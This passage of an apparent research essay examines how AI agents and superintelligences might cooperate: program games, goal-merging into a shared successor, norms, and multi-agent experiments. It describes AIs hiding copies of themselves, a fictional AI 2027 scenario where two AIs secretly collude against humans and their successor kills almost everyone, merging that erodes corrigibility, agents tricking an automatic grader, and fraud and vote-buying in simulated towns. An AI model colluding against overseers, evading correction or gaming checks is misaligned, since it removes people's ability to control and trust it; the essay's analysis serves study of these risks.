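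A short program helps only if it controls what the agent does. DiGiovanni and Clifton identify this requirement as a practical obstacle, and Duclaux and colleagues prove a theorem about what happens when it isn't met. If each player can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the other player but makes whatever move the player chooses, then equilibria in which players don't randomise between programs produce exactly the equilibrium outcomes of the original game. In a prisoner's dilemma, that means mutual defection. Testing an agent's behaviour has the same weakness if the agent can tell a test from the real situation.

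Even a program that is readable and in control may not be the whole agent. Program games assume that each player has one program, which makes all its moves. A superintelligence could submit an honest program and keep a copy of itself on another computer, free to attack once the deal was done. Inspecting the honest program would not reveal the copy. The other side would need to know what else the agent controlled, which might mean inspecting data centres or tracking chips. This seems harder than reading code, because it requires showing that no hidden copy exists. If a hidden copy could do little damage alone, though, a deal might be safe without such proof.

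### Experiments with language models

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had copies of the language model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. Each matchup had ten runs of ten stages. At each stage, both agents wrote a Python program after seeing the other's previous one, and the programs played a game for ten rounds. One game was the prisoner's dilemma. In the other, players collected coins on a grid and could harm their opponent by taking coins of the opponent's colour. The researchers told some agents simply to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive when it helped.

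The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents more often but didn't do much better than those opponents. Programs read their opponent's code most in the first stage and much less afterwards, as the agents learned to adapt between stages instead. In simulated populations, the plain payoff maximisers took over in the coin game, while in the prisoner's dilemma both a cooperative and a deceptive population were stable. Each program played ten rounds, so it could also punish defection by defecting in later rounds, without reading its opponent's code. The cooperation is therefore weak evidence that the agents had found program equilibria.

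*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) replaced code with strategies in plain English. In each pairing, one strategy reads the other's text, then either splits a sum of money equally or takes it all. Claude Opus 4.6 judged what each of nine strategies would do with every strategy, including itself. The best performer shared with exactly those that would share with it. The worst always took everything, and only the unconditionally generous strategy shared with it.

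Two of the cooperative strategies took from each other. One took from unconditional givers because such givers reward exploiters, and the other took from anyone who would take from an unconditional giver. The results favour cooperation partly because agents lost little by sharing, since receiving one share made up for giving about five. The judge also had no stake in the outcome, whereas a real agent might interpret an ambiguous strategy in its own favour.

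In practice, agents may know only that they are similar. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, giving them a score for their similarity to the other player and running ten trials at each score. Without a score, all the models except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. When given a score, six of the nine always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, with most of the change coming by 60–80%. These six models' main reasoning was that a similar player would probably make the same choice, so cooperating was in their own interest. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70% of trials at 80% similarity, but in none at 100%.

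This resembles a looser version of CliqueBot, but it is much easier to exploit because the models could not check the score. The Gemini and Claude models responded even to scores that were random. An agent could therefore win their cooperation by faking a resemblance and then defect.

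## Merging goals into a shared successor

Reading a rival's code helps only if that code controls everything the rival owns. Two agents might avoid part of this problem by building a new agent together, giving it a goal they both accept, and handing it everything they own. Writers on AI call this merging.

Wei Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compares merging goals to merging companies. Two companies that want to cooperate can trade, but they have to haggle and enforce contracts, and some deals fail because each side knows things the other doesn't. Suppose a mine is worth 40 to its owner and 60 to a rival company. Any price in between would suit both, but the sale may still fall through if each bluffs about what the mine is worth to it. If the companies merged, they would use the mine where it was worth most. However, a merged company has agency costs, the losses that arise because managers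 and employees have goals of their own, and these last as long as the company does.

Wei Dai argues that merged AIs could avoid agency costs, because their successor would want exactly what they had agreed it should want. They would need to check it only once, while building it, and he expects this to be much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running. If so, any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a singleton. Minds that can't merge but can rewrite themselves could each adopt the same combined goal instead, and a trusted third party could check that they had. That process might stop when only two groups were left, since there would be no third party to check them.

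### Why the shared goal would be a weighted sum

In Wei Dai's proposal, the successor maximises a weighted average of its makers' utility functions. The usual argument for this form is a theorem that Harsanyi published in 1955. Applied to a merger, it assumes the following:

- Each maker's preferences meet the four von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, so each maximises expected utility.
- The successor's preferences meet them too.
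- Everyone agrees on the probabilities.
- If all the makers prefer one lottery to another, so does the successor, and if they are all indifferent, it is indifferent too.

The successor's utility function is therefore a weighted sum of its makers' utility functions, plus a constant. Harsanyi's proof contained a mistake, but *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) notes that other economists have since proved the result in various ways.

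An example shows why other rules fail. Suppose outcome X is worth 10 to A and nothing to B, Y is worth nothing to A and 10 to B, and Z is worth 5 to each. A fair coin toss between X and Y is also worth 5 to each on average, so both makers are indifferent between the toss and Z, and the successor must be as well. If the successor judged each outcome by the worse-off maker's utility, it would score Z at 5 and both X and Y at 0, so it would prefer Z to the toss even though neither maker does. Multiplying the two utilities fails in the same way, with 25 for Z and 0 for the toss. A weighted sum passes because adding up the makers' utilities and then averaging over the toss gives the same result as averaging first and then adding.

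The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Because utility has no natural unit, doubling all of A's utilities has the same effect as doubling A's weight. According to *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, the standard objection to using the theorem to defend utilitarian ethics is that a sum of such utilities may have nothing to do with well-being. This objection doesn't apply to a merger, since the agents need only a goal they can both accept, but they still have to bargain over the weights.

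### Mergers that rational agents would refuse

Less than two months after his proposal, Wei Dai (2008), in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, gave two examples in which it breaks down.

In one example, an AI wants at least 60% of the accessible universe turned into paperclips, and another wants at least 60% turned into staples. Each values success at 1 and any other outcome at 0. At most one can succeed, and both could fail, for instance by fighting a ruinous war or taking half the universe each.

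Suppose a paperclip AI and a staple AI would each have a 30% chance of success in a war. A joint successor would have a 90% chance of success at making paperclips or an 85% chance at making staples, depending on which it tried. If it gives the two goals equal weight, it will always choose paperclips, because 90% is more than 85%. The staple AI can foresee this, so it prefers war. If the successor instead tossed a coin to decide which goal to pursue, the paperclip AI would succeed 45% of the time and the staple AI 42.5% of the time, so both would prefer that to war.

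But no expected utility maximiser prefers a coin toss to both of its possible results. With equal weights, the toss is worth 0.875 to the successor, less than the 0.9 it gets from paperclips. The makers could adjust the weights until the two goals had exactly equal value, but then the slightest change in the odds would make the successor pursue only one of them. Wei Dai concludes that two rational AIs may be willing to merge only into one that is irrational by the standard theory, and that we shouldn't expect AIs to follow that theory. The economist Peter Diamond raised a similar objection to Harsanyi in 1967, arguing that tossing a coin for something indivisible is fairer than giving it to one person outright. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) mentions the long debate about fairness that Diamond's paper belongs to.

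The departure from standard theory can be small. The AIs could toss the coin while building the successor and give it only the winning goal, which would make it an ordinary maximiser from then on. They would have to hand over their resources before the toss, or the loser could back out. The toss would also have to be final, because a successor that preferred tossing to either result would keep tossing forever.

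In Wei Dai's other example, which involves beliefs, two AIs find an alien safe with a combination lock. Each values the contents at 3. Trying a combination costs a dollar, which either AI could otherwise spend on something worth 2. Each is 90% sure of its own guess at the combination, but their guesses differ. If they stay separate, each expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 from trying its guess, which is more than 2, so both try. A successor that averaged their beliefs would give each guess a 45% chance. It would expect only 0.45 × 3 = 1.35 from trying either one, so it would try neither. The AIs know this and refuse to merge.

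At most one of the guesses is right, so an outsider might well think the successor's caution is sensible. The AIs refuse because each is confident that the other is wrong. If rational agents with the same information always agree, as Harsanyi believed, the AIs could solve this problem by telling each other everything they knew. But AIs from different developers might start from different assumptions and still disagree. A 1979 theorem by Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser, cited in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025), shows that the difficulty is general. Unless a group defers to one member, it can't combine its members' beliefs and values separately and still be sure of respecting every choice they all favour.

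### A successor that settles bets

Agents with different beliefs can still merge if the successor doesn't average those beliefs. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a robot that will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values half the cake at 20, all of it at 30 and none at 0. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. Cutting the cake in half gives each of them a value of 20, but if the robot gives Alice the whole cake when it is red and Bob the whole cake when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

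In effect, Alice and Bob have made a bet. The cake's colour doesn't affect how much either of them enjoys it, so a robot that gave their interests fixed weights couldn't settle the bet. With equal weights, for example, the robot would cut the cake in half whatever its colour.

Critch and Russell prove that an efficient successor must instead choose, at every step, the action that maximises

w_A × P_A × E_A + w_B × P_B × E_B.

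Here w_A is A's starting weight, and P_A is the probability, under A's original beliefs, of everything the successor has observed so far. E_A is the utility that A would expect from the action under A's own beliefs. B's terms are defined the same way. The successor therefore gives more weight to whichever party predicted its observations better. If the parties have the same beliefs, P_A and P_B are always equal, and the rule reduces to Harsanyi's weighted sum.

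Suppose a successor starts by giving A's and B's goals equal weight. It surveys one asteroid a year for two years, and after each survey it divides 100 units of energy between the two sets of goals. A thinks every survey has an 80% chance of finding metal, while B thinks the chance is 40%. If each one's utility for the year is the logarithm of its share, extra energy is worth less the more it already has, and the efficient split is in proportion to the current weights. If the first survey finds metal, the weights are then in the ratio 0.8 to 0.4, so A gets two-thirds of the energy.

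| First survey | Year 1 split (A–B) | Second survey | Year 2 split (A–B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metal | 67–33 | Metal | 80–20 |
| Metal | 67–33 | No metal | 40–60 |
| No metal | 25–75 | Metal | 40–60 |
| No metal | 25–75 | No metal | 10–90 |

Given its own beliefs, A values this as much as a guaranteed 55 units in the first year and 59 in the second. For B, the figures are 54 and 58. Both therefore prefer it to an even split, though they can't both be right about the asteroids.

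The same approach solves the lock problem. If each AI gets the contents when its own guess works, a successor that judges each AI's prospects by that AI's beliefs will try both combinations, and each AI again expects 2.7.

If ten surveys in a row found metal, A's weight would be 1,024 times B's, and the successor would hardly pursue B's goals. B would have accepted this risk in advance, but would surely regret it. Human parties to such a contract might not honour it after losing their bets, as Critch and Russell note, but an AI that had already handed over everything could not back out.

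*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) lists several problems that the rule leaves open. The rule assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree. But if Alice thinks Bob has seen something she hasn't, she should treat his opinion as evidence, and she might give up some weight in exchange for what he knows. The parties also have reasons to lie about their beliefs, their goals and how well they would do without a deal. Finally, efficiency doesn't make a deal acceptable, since a successor that served Alice and ignored Bob would also be efficient.

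### A fictional merger

One ending of AI 2027, a fictional scenario published in 2025, includes a merger of this kind. An American AI called Agent-5 and a Chinese one called DeepCent-2 have goals that differ from each other's and from those their developers intended. In 2028 they secretly agree to support each other against humans. By 2029 both countries have built up huge arsenals, and the AIs propose a peace deal in which a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, will replace them both. Consensus-1 pursues a compromise between the two AIs' own goals, though humans believe its goal is for America and China to flourish. In 2030 it kills almost everyone.

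The scenario also explains how rivals might carry out such a handover without trusting each other. They replace the old AIs gradually, under mutual inspection. If one side breaks the deal when the replacement is 30% complete, it has to fight the 30% of its own infrastructure that already runs the successor, as well as all of its rival's. Either side could hide a data centre full of old AIs, but once most of its infrastructure ran the successor, the successor would help find the data centre. This gives little protection at the start, but at that point neither side has handed over much.

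### Whether real AIs could merge

An AI could cheat by hiding a copy of itself, which could make it harder to catch than a human who breaks a contract. A gradual handover reduces this danger. The AIs could also make it safe for A to hand over its share first by designing the successor to act exactly as A would unless B also hands over its share.

All of this depends on both AIs understanding what they are building. Gatlen points out in *AI 2027 response* that Agent-5 might be far more capable than its Chinese partner, which then couldn't tell whether the design contained a trick. The weaker AI would demand better terms to cover the risk, and Agent-5 might refuse them. Wei Dai's claim that a new agent is easier to check than an old one is therefore most convincing when the AIs building it are about equally capable.

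Gatlen suggests that the AIs might prefer a lottery. Suppose a fight would destroy both half the time, while Agent-5 would win 40% of the time and its rival 10%. They could agree to delete one AI at random, with an 80% chance that Agent-5 survives and a 20% chance that its rival does. This would double each one's chance of survival without combining their goals. But like Wei Dai's die roll, the lottery fails if nothing can make the loser accept the result, as Gatlen concedes. A merger that weighted their goals 80 to 20 would avoid that problem. If extra resources were worth less to each AI the more it had, the merger would also be better for both than the lottery.

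A further objection is that AIs may have no explicit utility functions to combine. A neural network's goals may be spread across billions of numbers that also serve other functions. Gatlen guesses there is a 90% chance that Agent-5 would need more than a year to extract its values and transplant them with over 99% accuracy.

The AIs might not have to write their goals down. If each had a network that could score outcomes, the successor could add up the scores. But a network that scores familiar outcomes accurately may be badly wrong about the strange ones that a powerful successor would discover. The successor might then get a high score from one AI's network without giving that AI anything it wanted. Even so, an AI might do better with a successor that had an imperfect copy of its goals than with a war that destroyed half of its resources, but only if small errors in the copy had small effects.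 Competition might also favour AIs whose goals were easy to separate from the rest of the network, because only they could merge.

Some critics think merging is just another name for efficient bargaining. When agents have the same beliefs, any efficient deal maximises some weighted sum of their utilities, so predicting that they will merge into an agent that maximises such a sum is much like predicting that they will reach an efficient deal. The critics are right that merging doesn't make bargaining easier. Two AIs that have each committed to accepting no less than 60% of the weight can't merge. And if weights depend on military strength, each AI has a reason to build weapons before negotiating.

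Merging lets the parties enforce a deal without a court, because they no longer control anything they could use to break it. It also matters a great deal to outsiders, because humans might be able to play two superintelligences off against each other, even if the two trade efficiently, but would lose that option once they merged into a single agent.

### Law and human control

In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Wei Dai (2019) concludes that if AIs could easily merge or coordinate in some other way, they would not need laws to keep the peace among themselves. This undermines the economist Robin Hanson's hope that the same laws would protect humans. However, law would become unnecessary only if nearly all powerful agents merged, because any left outside would still need some way to settle disputes.

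Wei Dai also concludes that corrigible agents, which let humans correct them or shut them down, may be unable to merge with others. Suppose A is corrigible, B isn't, and they plan a successor that gives their goals equal weight. If A's humans could rewrite the successor later, they could remove B's goals, so B will insist on a successor they can't change. A can't agree to this without giving up its humans' control. Two corrigible agents would have the same problem if they answered to rival governments. If merging is a large advantage, corrigible agents will lose out to those that can merge, and developers will be under pressure to make their systems less corrigible.

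This pressure would be weaker if agents could get most of the benefits without combining their goals. Another fictional scenario, *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, written in early 2026 with help from the team behind AI 2027, describes one way to do this. Its version of Consensus-1 enforces a division of space among three AIs. Two of them, whose goals conflict with those of humans, get 50% and 25%. The third, Elara-3, manages the remaining 25% for the United States and its allies, and reports the negotiations to the White House, which accepts the deal. A corrigible agent could join such an arrangement, because its humans could still correct it and decide what it did with its share, and would have to give up only control of the enforcer.

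An enforcer also needs only rules about who may use what, not a copy of anyone's values. But setting one up could be very disruptive. In the scenario, countries shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power for several months, until they can build chips that run only Consensus-1. The scenario's author tried other endings and found problems with them, but acknowledges taking Consensus-1 from AI 2027, so the scenario adds little independent support for the idea. If superintelligences chose an enforcer over a merger, they would have something much like a government, and law would matter after all.

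## How norms and governments form among agents

The fictional Consensus-1 is a government that AIs set up all at once, by treaty. Human societies acquired most of their rules more gradually, and many of those rules work without anyone in charge. Agents with different goals might develop rules the same way, but some kinds of rules are much harder to maintain than others.

### Conventions, norms and institutions

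A convention is a practice that each agent wants to follow as long as the others do, such as driving on the left. An agent that breaks it mostly hurts itself, so the others don't need to punish it. A norm is a shared rule that an agent would sometimes gain by breaking, such as a limit on how many fish each boat may catch. It lasts only if others respond when someone breaks it. An institution is a lasting set of rules with ways to enforce them, such as a court.

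Suppose ten agents share a computer that can run 100 jobs an hour. They might have a convention for formatting requests and a norm that each agent runs no more than ten jobs an hour. A scheduler that counted the jobs and blocked any agent over its limit would be an institution.

Repeated interaction is often enough to create a convention, because agents can see what the others do and match it. In experiments by Ashery and colleagues, which Lee and colleagues review, language models settled on shared conventions without central direction. The populations also developed strong collective biases, even though the individual agents had none. This can happen if one option gains a small lead by chance and agents matching the majority then widen it. The experiments had only two competing conventions and nearly identical agents, so they don't show how easily agents from rival developers would agree.

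Anthropic found something like a convention of ownership when it had teams of 10 to 80 agents build a computer game over 12 hours. Agents running on older models edited the same files and abandoned many of their changes because of conflicts. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents completed most of their changes, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents shared files extensively and still completed most of their changes.

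### When repeated dealing is enough

Norms are harder to sustain. In the game with the caps, Bill and Rose both keep because they play only once. Suppose instead that each round is followed by another with probability δ, and that both play grim trigger, giving until the other player keeps and then keeping forever.

If both players give in every round, each gets an average total of 2/(1 − δ). A player who cheats in the first round gets 3 in that round and 1 in every later round, for an average total of 3 + δ/(1 − δ).

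| Chance of another round | Total from giving | Total from cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| 50% | 4 | 4 |
| 80% | 10 | 7 |

Cheating therefore doesn't pay if the chance of another round is at least 50%. In general, the threshold is

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P),

where T is the payoff for cheating a cooperator, R is the payoff for mutual cooperation and P is the payoff for mutual refusal. A larger temptation raises it. If cheating once were worth 20 instead of 3, the chance of another round would have to be about 95%.

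The players must also be unsure which round is the last. If they knew, they would both keep in that round because neither could retaliate afterward. They would then have nothing to lose by keeping in the round before, and so on back to the start. The victim must be able to retaliate, which a first strike could prevent.

Even a high chance of another round doesn't guarantee cooperation, because mutual keeping is still an equilibrium, as it is in program games. Under grim trigger, one mistake also ends cooperation for good. Tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, lets a player who has cheated return to cooperation, and it did particularly well in a computer tournament run by the political scientist Robert Axelrod.

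### Reputation and punishment by third parties

In a large society, agents may rarely meet the same partner twice, so a victim may never be able to retaliate. Reputation can replace retaliation if later partners know what an agent has done. Suppose everyone gives to partners with a clean record and keeps against known cheats. With an 80% chance of another round, an honest agent gets 10 on average. An agent that always cheats gets 7 on average if every later partner knows about it, but 11 if only half of them do. Honesty does at least as well as cheating only if each later partner has at least a 62.5% chance of knowing.

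Third parties who punish a cheat can damage their own reputations. Suppose Rose cheats Bill and then meets Carol, who keeps her cap to punish Rose. Anyone who sees only that Carol kept her cap will take her for a cheat. A record that also showed what Rose had done before would clear Carol's name. It would also expose agents that still give to known cheats. Game theorists call these agents second-order free riders, because they benefit from the norm but leave others to enforce it.

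Punishment can have a direct cost too. If a thief takes 1 unit of resources from each of ten agents and stopping the thief costs 5 units, the group gains by stopping it, but no agent gains by doing so alone. The ten agents could each pay 0.5 units to a guard, which would begin an institution. But each would prefer not to pay, and the guard could steal too. Institutions therefore still depend on reputation and punishment. The agents must be willing to dismiss a dishonest guard, and each will obey an honest one only if it expects most of the others to do the same.

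Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared informal and formal arrangements for cooperation. They had six language models make more than 50,000 decisions in four games like the prisoner's dilemma, and told each model to maximise its own points. In the arrangements based on repetition and reputation, there was an 80% chance of another round after each one. In two other arrangements, the models proposed and voted on a mediator or a contract.

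A mediator plays on behalf of any agent that delegates its move, and might cooperate only if everyone has delegated. A contract changes the payoffs. In the cap game, for instance, a contract could require a player who keeps while the other gives to hand over 1.5. The keeper would then get 1.5 instead of 3, and the giver 1.5 instead of 0, so each player would do better by giving, whatever the other did.

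The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved, where 0% means everyone defects and 100% means everyone cooperates. The last column shows the result after simulated selection, in which models with higher scores became more common.

| Arrangement | At first | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Repeated play with one partner | 59% | 99% |
| Changing partners, with each partner's record | 32% | Not measured |
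| Changing partners, with earlier partners' records too | 23% | Not measured |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

In theory, full cooperation can be an equilibrium under every arrangement except the first. Reputation probably did badly because the models handled it badly. They cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record, and they cooperated more when another round was less likely. In theory, they should have done the opposite in both cases, and a superintelligence would presumably not make these mistakes. Mediators and contracts succeeded, but the researchers' software enforced them perfectly. Agents on their own would first have to build something that could enforce them this well.

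### Agents that can be copied or renamed

Human reputations work partly because a person has one body and one lasting identity, and can't easily move to a place where nobody knows them. AI agents may have none of these constraints. Anthropic notes that an agent can be copied or given a new purpose at will, and that agents now enter markets "with no reputation to lose".

Suppose an agent can cheat and then return under a new name. In the reputation example, it would get 3 in every round, for an average total of 15, while an honest agent would average 10. A new name would have to cost at least 1.25 to make this unprofitable. Charging newcomers an entry fee is one solution, but honest newcomers would have to pay it as well.

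Copying also weakens punishment. Deleting one of a million copies does little to deter the others if they all serve the same goal and don't care which of them survive. Taking away their energy or computing hardware would still hinder them, however many copies there were. Norms among superintelligences might therefore be tied to resources rather than to named agents, because resources are harder to duplicate.

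Copies could also make reputation more powerful. If a million agents run on the same model, a partner that catches one of them cheating learns something about all the rest. Copies that share a goal would then have a strong reason to keep one another honest. But copies working for different users might not care about damaging the others' reputation.

### Five worlds with the same rules

Researchers have looked for norms in simulated societies of language models since 2023. In Smallville, a Stanford simulation from that year, agents remembered events and reflected on them while living together for up to seven simulated days. Project Sid (2024) put larger populations in the video game Minecraft for four hours. Its agents took up specialised roles, managed resources together and spread a religion. GovSim (2024) studied how language models manage shared resources.

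These simulations were short or narrow. Smallville and Project Sid also each used models from a single vendor and had only informal norms. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) ran five simulated towns for 15 days each, with ten agents per town and a formal government. Four towns each used a different model, and the fifth mixed all four. Everything else was the same, including the agents' roles and starting resources.

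The agents had more than 120 tools, some of which worked only in certain places. They had to spend credits to restore their energy, and an agent that ran out of energy died. They could earn credits by presenting their achievements to the other agents, who voted on which of them deserved the credits. They could also steal credits, punch each other or set fire to buildings, though their instructions described these acts as criminal.

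Each town began with the same five-article constitution. A proposal could change the constitution, create a tool, or add or remove an agent, and it passed if at least 70% of all agents supported it. One article held agents responsible for their past actions even if they copied or renamed themselves. No town added an agent, so this article got little testing.

The crime figures cover successful punches, thefts and arson. The totals for the Gemini, Grok and GPT-5-mini towns come from 虎嗅网's *Emergence AI发布Emergence World测试* (2026), a Chinese summary of the results.

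| Model | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favour |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | Moderate number of votes, 55–85% in favour |
| Mixed | 3 | 237 | Most votes of any town, close to 55% in favour |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | Few proposals, most votes in favour |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | No votes |

Grok's town died out within four days. Its agents began fighting within hours, and a punch often led to threats and thefts in return. GPT-5-mini's agents hardly fought, but they ran out of energy and were all dead by day seven.

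It is doubtful that crime destroyed Grok's town, because Gemini's town also had about 46 crimes a day and lost nobody. Agents could die only by running out of energy or by a vote to remove them, so violence could kill them only indirectly, for instance if theft left a victim unable to recharge. Across the five towns, a low crime rate was not necessary for survival, nor was it enough to ensure it.

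Gemini's town also shows that written rules may achieve little. Its agents added 12 articles to the constitution, but crime continued at a nearly constant rate throughout the 15 days.

Claude's town looks the most successful, though its agents may have approved measures too readily. They passed twelve within the first simulated day, including a tax on inactivity and a rule that public research claims must be testable, and eventually added 32 articles to the constitution. Akkil and colleagues regard approval above 85% as a sign of rubber-stamping, but add that the large number of votes suggests real engagement. The agents approved measures at this rate even though their instructions told them not to vote for everything.

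The voting system may have made the agents in Claude's town look more united than they were. The proposer counted as a supporter, so a proposal needed only six more votes, and it passed automatically once it had them. The average proposal received 5.7 votes. Up to three agents could therefore have disagreed with a proposal without having the chance to vote against it.

Claude's town had little crime, but it still had a problem with fraud. Akkil and colleagues checked suspicious statements against records of how many credits each agent held. They confirmed 18 cases in Claude's town in which an agent begged for credits and falsely claimed to have none, compared with seven in the mixed town, four in Grok's and three in Gemini's. The count exaggerates the number of schemes, because the same lie told to five agents counts as five cases. Grok's agents also had much less time to lie before they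 died.

Bribery was less successful. Grok's agents made about 25 offers to buy votes, but Akkil and colleagues could confirm only two completed trades of any kind across all five towns. In one, two agents voted for each other's proposals, and in the other, the buyer paid for a vote but the seller later returned the money. Most offers failed, as one would expect when neither side can enforce a promise.

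All of these results come from small populations, and the published figures describe one representative run for each town. Repeated runs had the same general outcomes but different numbers. The models were cheap versions, and newer ones have since surpassed them. Some of the trouble also came from the agents' instructions. The "conflict mediator" was told to manufacture conflict and the "intel specialist" to take what it could, and all the agents could gain influence by punching or intimidating others. Claude's agents had the same instructions and committed no crimes, so the instructions can't be the whole explanation, but there would probably have been less crime without them.

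The experiment's designers gave the agents a ready-made government, with a town hall, a voting rule and an administrator that carried out every decision. The experiment therefore tested whether agents would use an institution, and it provides little evidence about whether they could build one.

### The same model in different company

The mixed town had two Claude, two GPT-5-mini, three Grok and three Gemini agents. The table shows the percentage of each model's actions that broke the rules against violence, theft and arson.

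| Model | In its own town | In the mixed town |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0.04% |

Grok's crime rate was about nine-tenths lower in the mixed town than in its own town. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the more peaceful majority restrained Grok's agents. Alternatively, Grok's agents may have had fewer attacks to avenge, since two Gemini agents committed 91% of the crimes in the mixed town. Either way, Grok's behaviour in its own town was a poor guide to its behaviour among others. The difference comes from one run with three Grok agents, so its exact size means little.

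Claude's behaviour changed very little in the mixed town. A Claude agent called Kade had committed no offences in 1,826 actions in Claude's own town. In the mixed town, a Gemini agent called Flora burned down Kade's home twice and the public library twice. Kade then threatened Flora once and stole from it twice, but committed no other offences in 4,122 actions.

Akkil and colleagues describe this as normative drift, in which an agent's standards shift towards those of the agents around it. But Kade's offences were all aimed at the agent that had attacked it, so they could equally have been attempts to enforce the norm against arson. An observer who saw only the thefts would have trouble telling drift from enforcement, just as Carol's neighbours would in the cap game. Flora and Kade's town had a police station where agents could file complaints, but nothing reliably stopped an arsonist.

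### Norms that nobody can enforce

In a Google DeepMind experiment that Clark (2026) describes in *Import AI 472*, many agents objected to cheating but had no way to stop it. A hundred agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on 71 math problems. Their instructions forbade cheating, and the system posted every accepted solution in a library that all of them could read. After about an hour, when the agents had correctly solved 37 problems, one found a way to trick the automatic grader. The trick spread through the library, and within 27 minutes agents had claimed to solve the other 34.

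Nine agents cheated readily and five more joined in after some hesitation, partly because cheaters kept taking problems that honest agents were still working on. Another 24 refused to cheat and protested. They warned others, reported the flaw and suggested repairs, and one went on strike. The remaining 62 never noticed.

Of the 38 agents that knew about the cheating, 24 objected. They failed to stop it because they couldn't remove false solutions or penalise cheats, and nobody was reading their reports. The rule they were defending came from their instructions, so the experiment doesn't show that they would have developed it themselves. It does suggest that widespread disapproval is not enough to stop cheating when it is quick and profitable.

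Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that instructions such as warnings and appeals to fairness also often failed when agents could still gain from exploitation and nothing in the environment prevented it. In one experiment from their paper, *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, agents competed for cheap computing time and could pay to move up the queue. Two agents could end up favouring each other and delaying everyone else, though nobody had told them to cooperate.

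When agents flooded the job queue in Anthropic's experiment, they had no way to coordinate except through the queue. They soon wrote programs that asked for a slot 30 times a second, and in one run the system accepted only about one request in 20,000. An extra request takes an agent almost no effort and slightly improves its chances, while the congestion affects every agent. Restraint by one agent doesn't help, because if it asked only once a minute, each of its rivals would make 1,800 requests in the same time.

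The ratio doesn't show how much useful work the agents lost, because most of the requests were presumably repeats. It is also weak evidence about agents that can talk to each other. Anthropic suggests a forum where agents could agree on a protocol, but thinks its success would depend on the agents' instructions and on the underlying model's tendency to collaborate. A limit built into the queue would be more reliable if the agents couldn't get around it.

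### Detecting lies and sharing what agents know

Reputation and punishment do more harm than good if agents act on false information. A follow-up, Emergence World 2, published in September 2026, ran seven worlds for 16 days and exposed the agents to phishing and false information. 杨's *AI模拟实验现失控行为* reports that agents in one scenario believed what others told them without checking and voted to "kill" another agent. Requiring a vote does not prevent this, because a false accusation can persuade a majority.

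Anthropic tested whether models could learn whom to trust. An agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, but nobody warned the agent that a scout might be unreliable. The agent could find the liar only by noticing that one scout's reports contradicted the others. As this rate increased, the accuracy of Sonnet models fell to 62%, while that of Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. Newer models generally did better.

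In one test, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, but each agent also knew something the others didn't, and together these facts favoured the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups of other models did so 17–36% of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin, although a single agent with all the facts was almost always right. When groups chose wrongly, their agents either didn't mention what only they knew or gave way to the apparent consensus.

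Making agents more trusting would help them share facts but also make them easier to deceive. Anthropic points out that human institutions avoid this trade-off by changing incentives. A court, for instance, gives less weight to witnesses with something to gain but protects a lone witness.

More capable models seem better at both tasks, which is a hopeful sign for superintelligences. But the lying scout followed a script and didn't adapt when the agent grew suspicious, and the members of each group had no reason to hide what they knew. In a society of superintelligences with different goals, the liars would be as clever as their victims, and many agents would benefit from keeping secrets.

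### What would carry over to superintelligences

The condition for cooperation in a repeated game applies to any agent that meets its assumptions. Superintelligences might last indefinitely and keep complete records, so future dealings would matter more to them than to humans, and cheating would be easier to trace. But one successful betrayal could also be worth far more to them, which makes the condition harder to meet. An agent that expects to outgrow its rivals also has less to fear from their retaliation. Norms should therefore be most stable among superintelligences whose relative power changes slowly.

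We can learn almost nothing about superintelligences from the crime rates in Emergence World, because the rates varied enormously even among models of the same generation. Enforcement seems more likely to remain important among superintelligences, because the need for it comes from the incentives and not from the models' mistakes. An agent that is better at finding profitable strategies will also be better at finding profitable ways to break a rule.

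Enforcement is also where the experiments differ most from a society of superintelligences. A platform carried out the votes in Emergence World and the contracts in the study by Tewolde and colleagues, and the agents had no way to overrule it. Superintelligences could probably overrule any platform humans built, so they would have to enforce rules among themselves. Nine agents can easily restrain a tenth that is only as strong as each of them, but if one agent is stronger than all the others combined, they can't restrain it, and it has no need to follow their rules.

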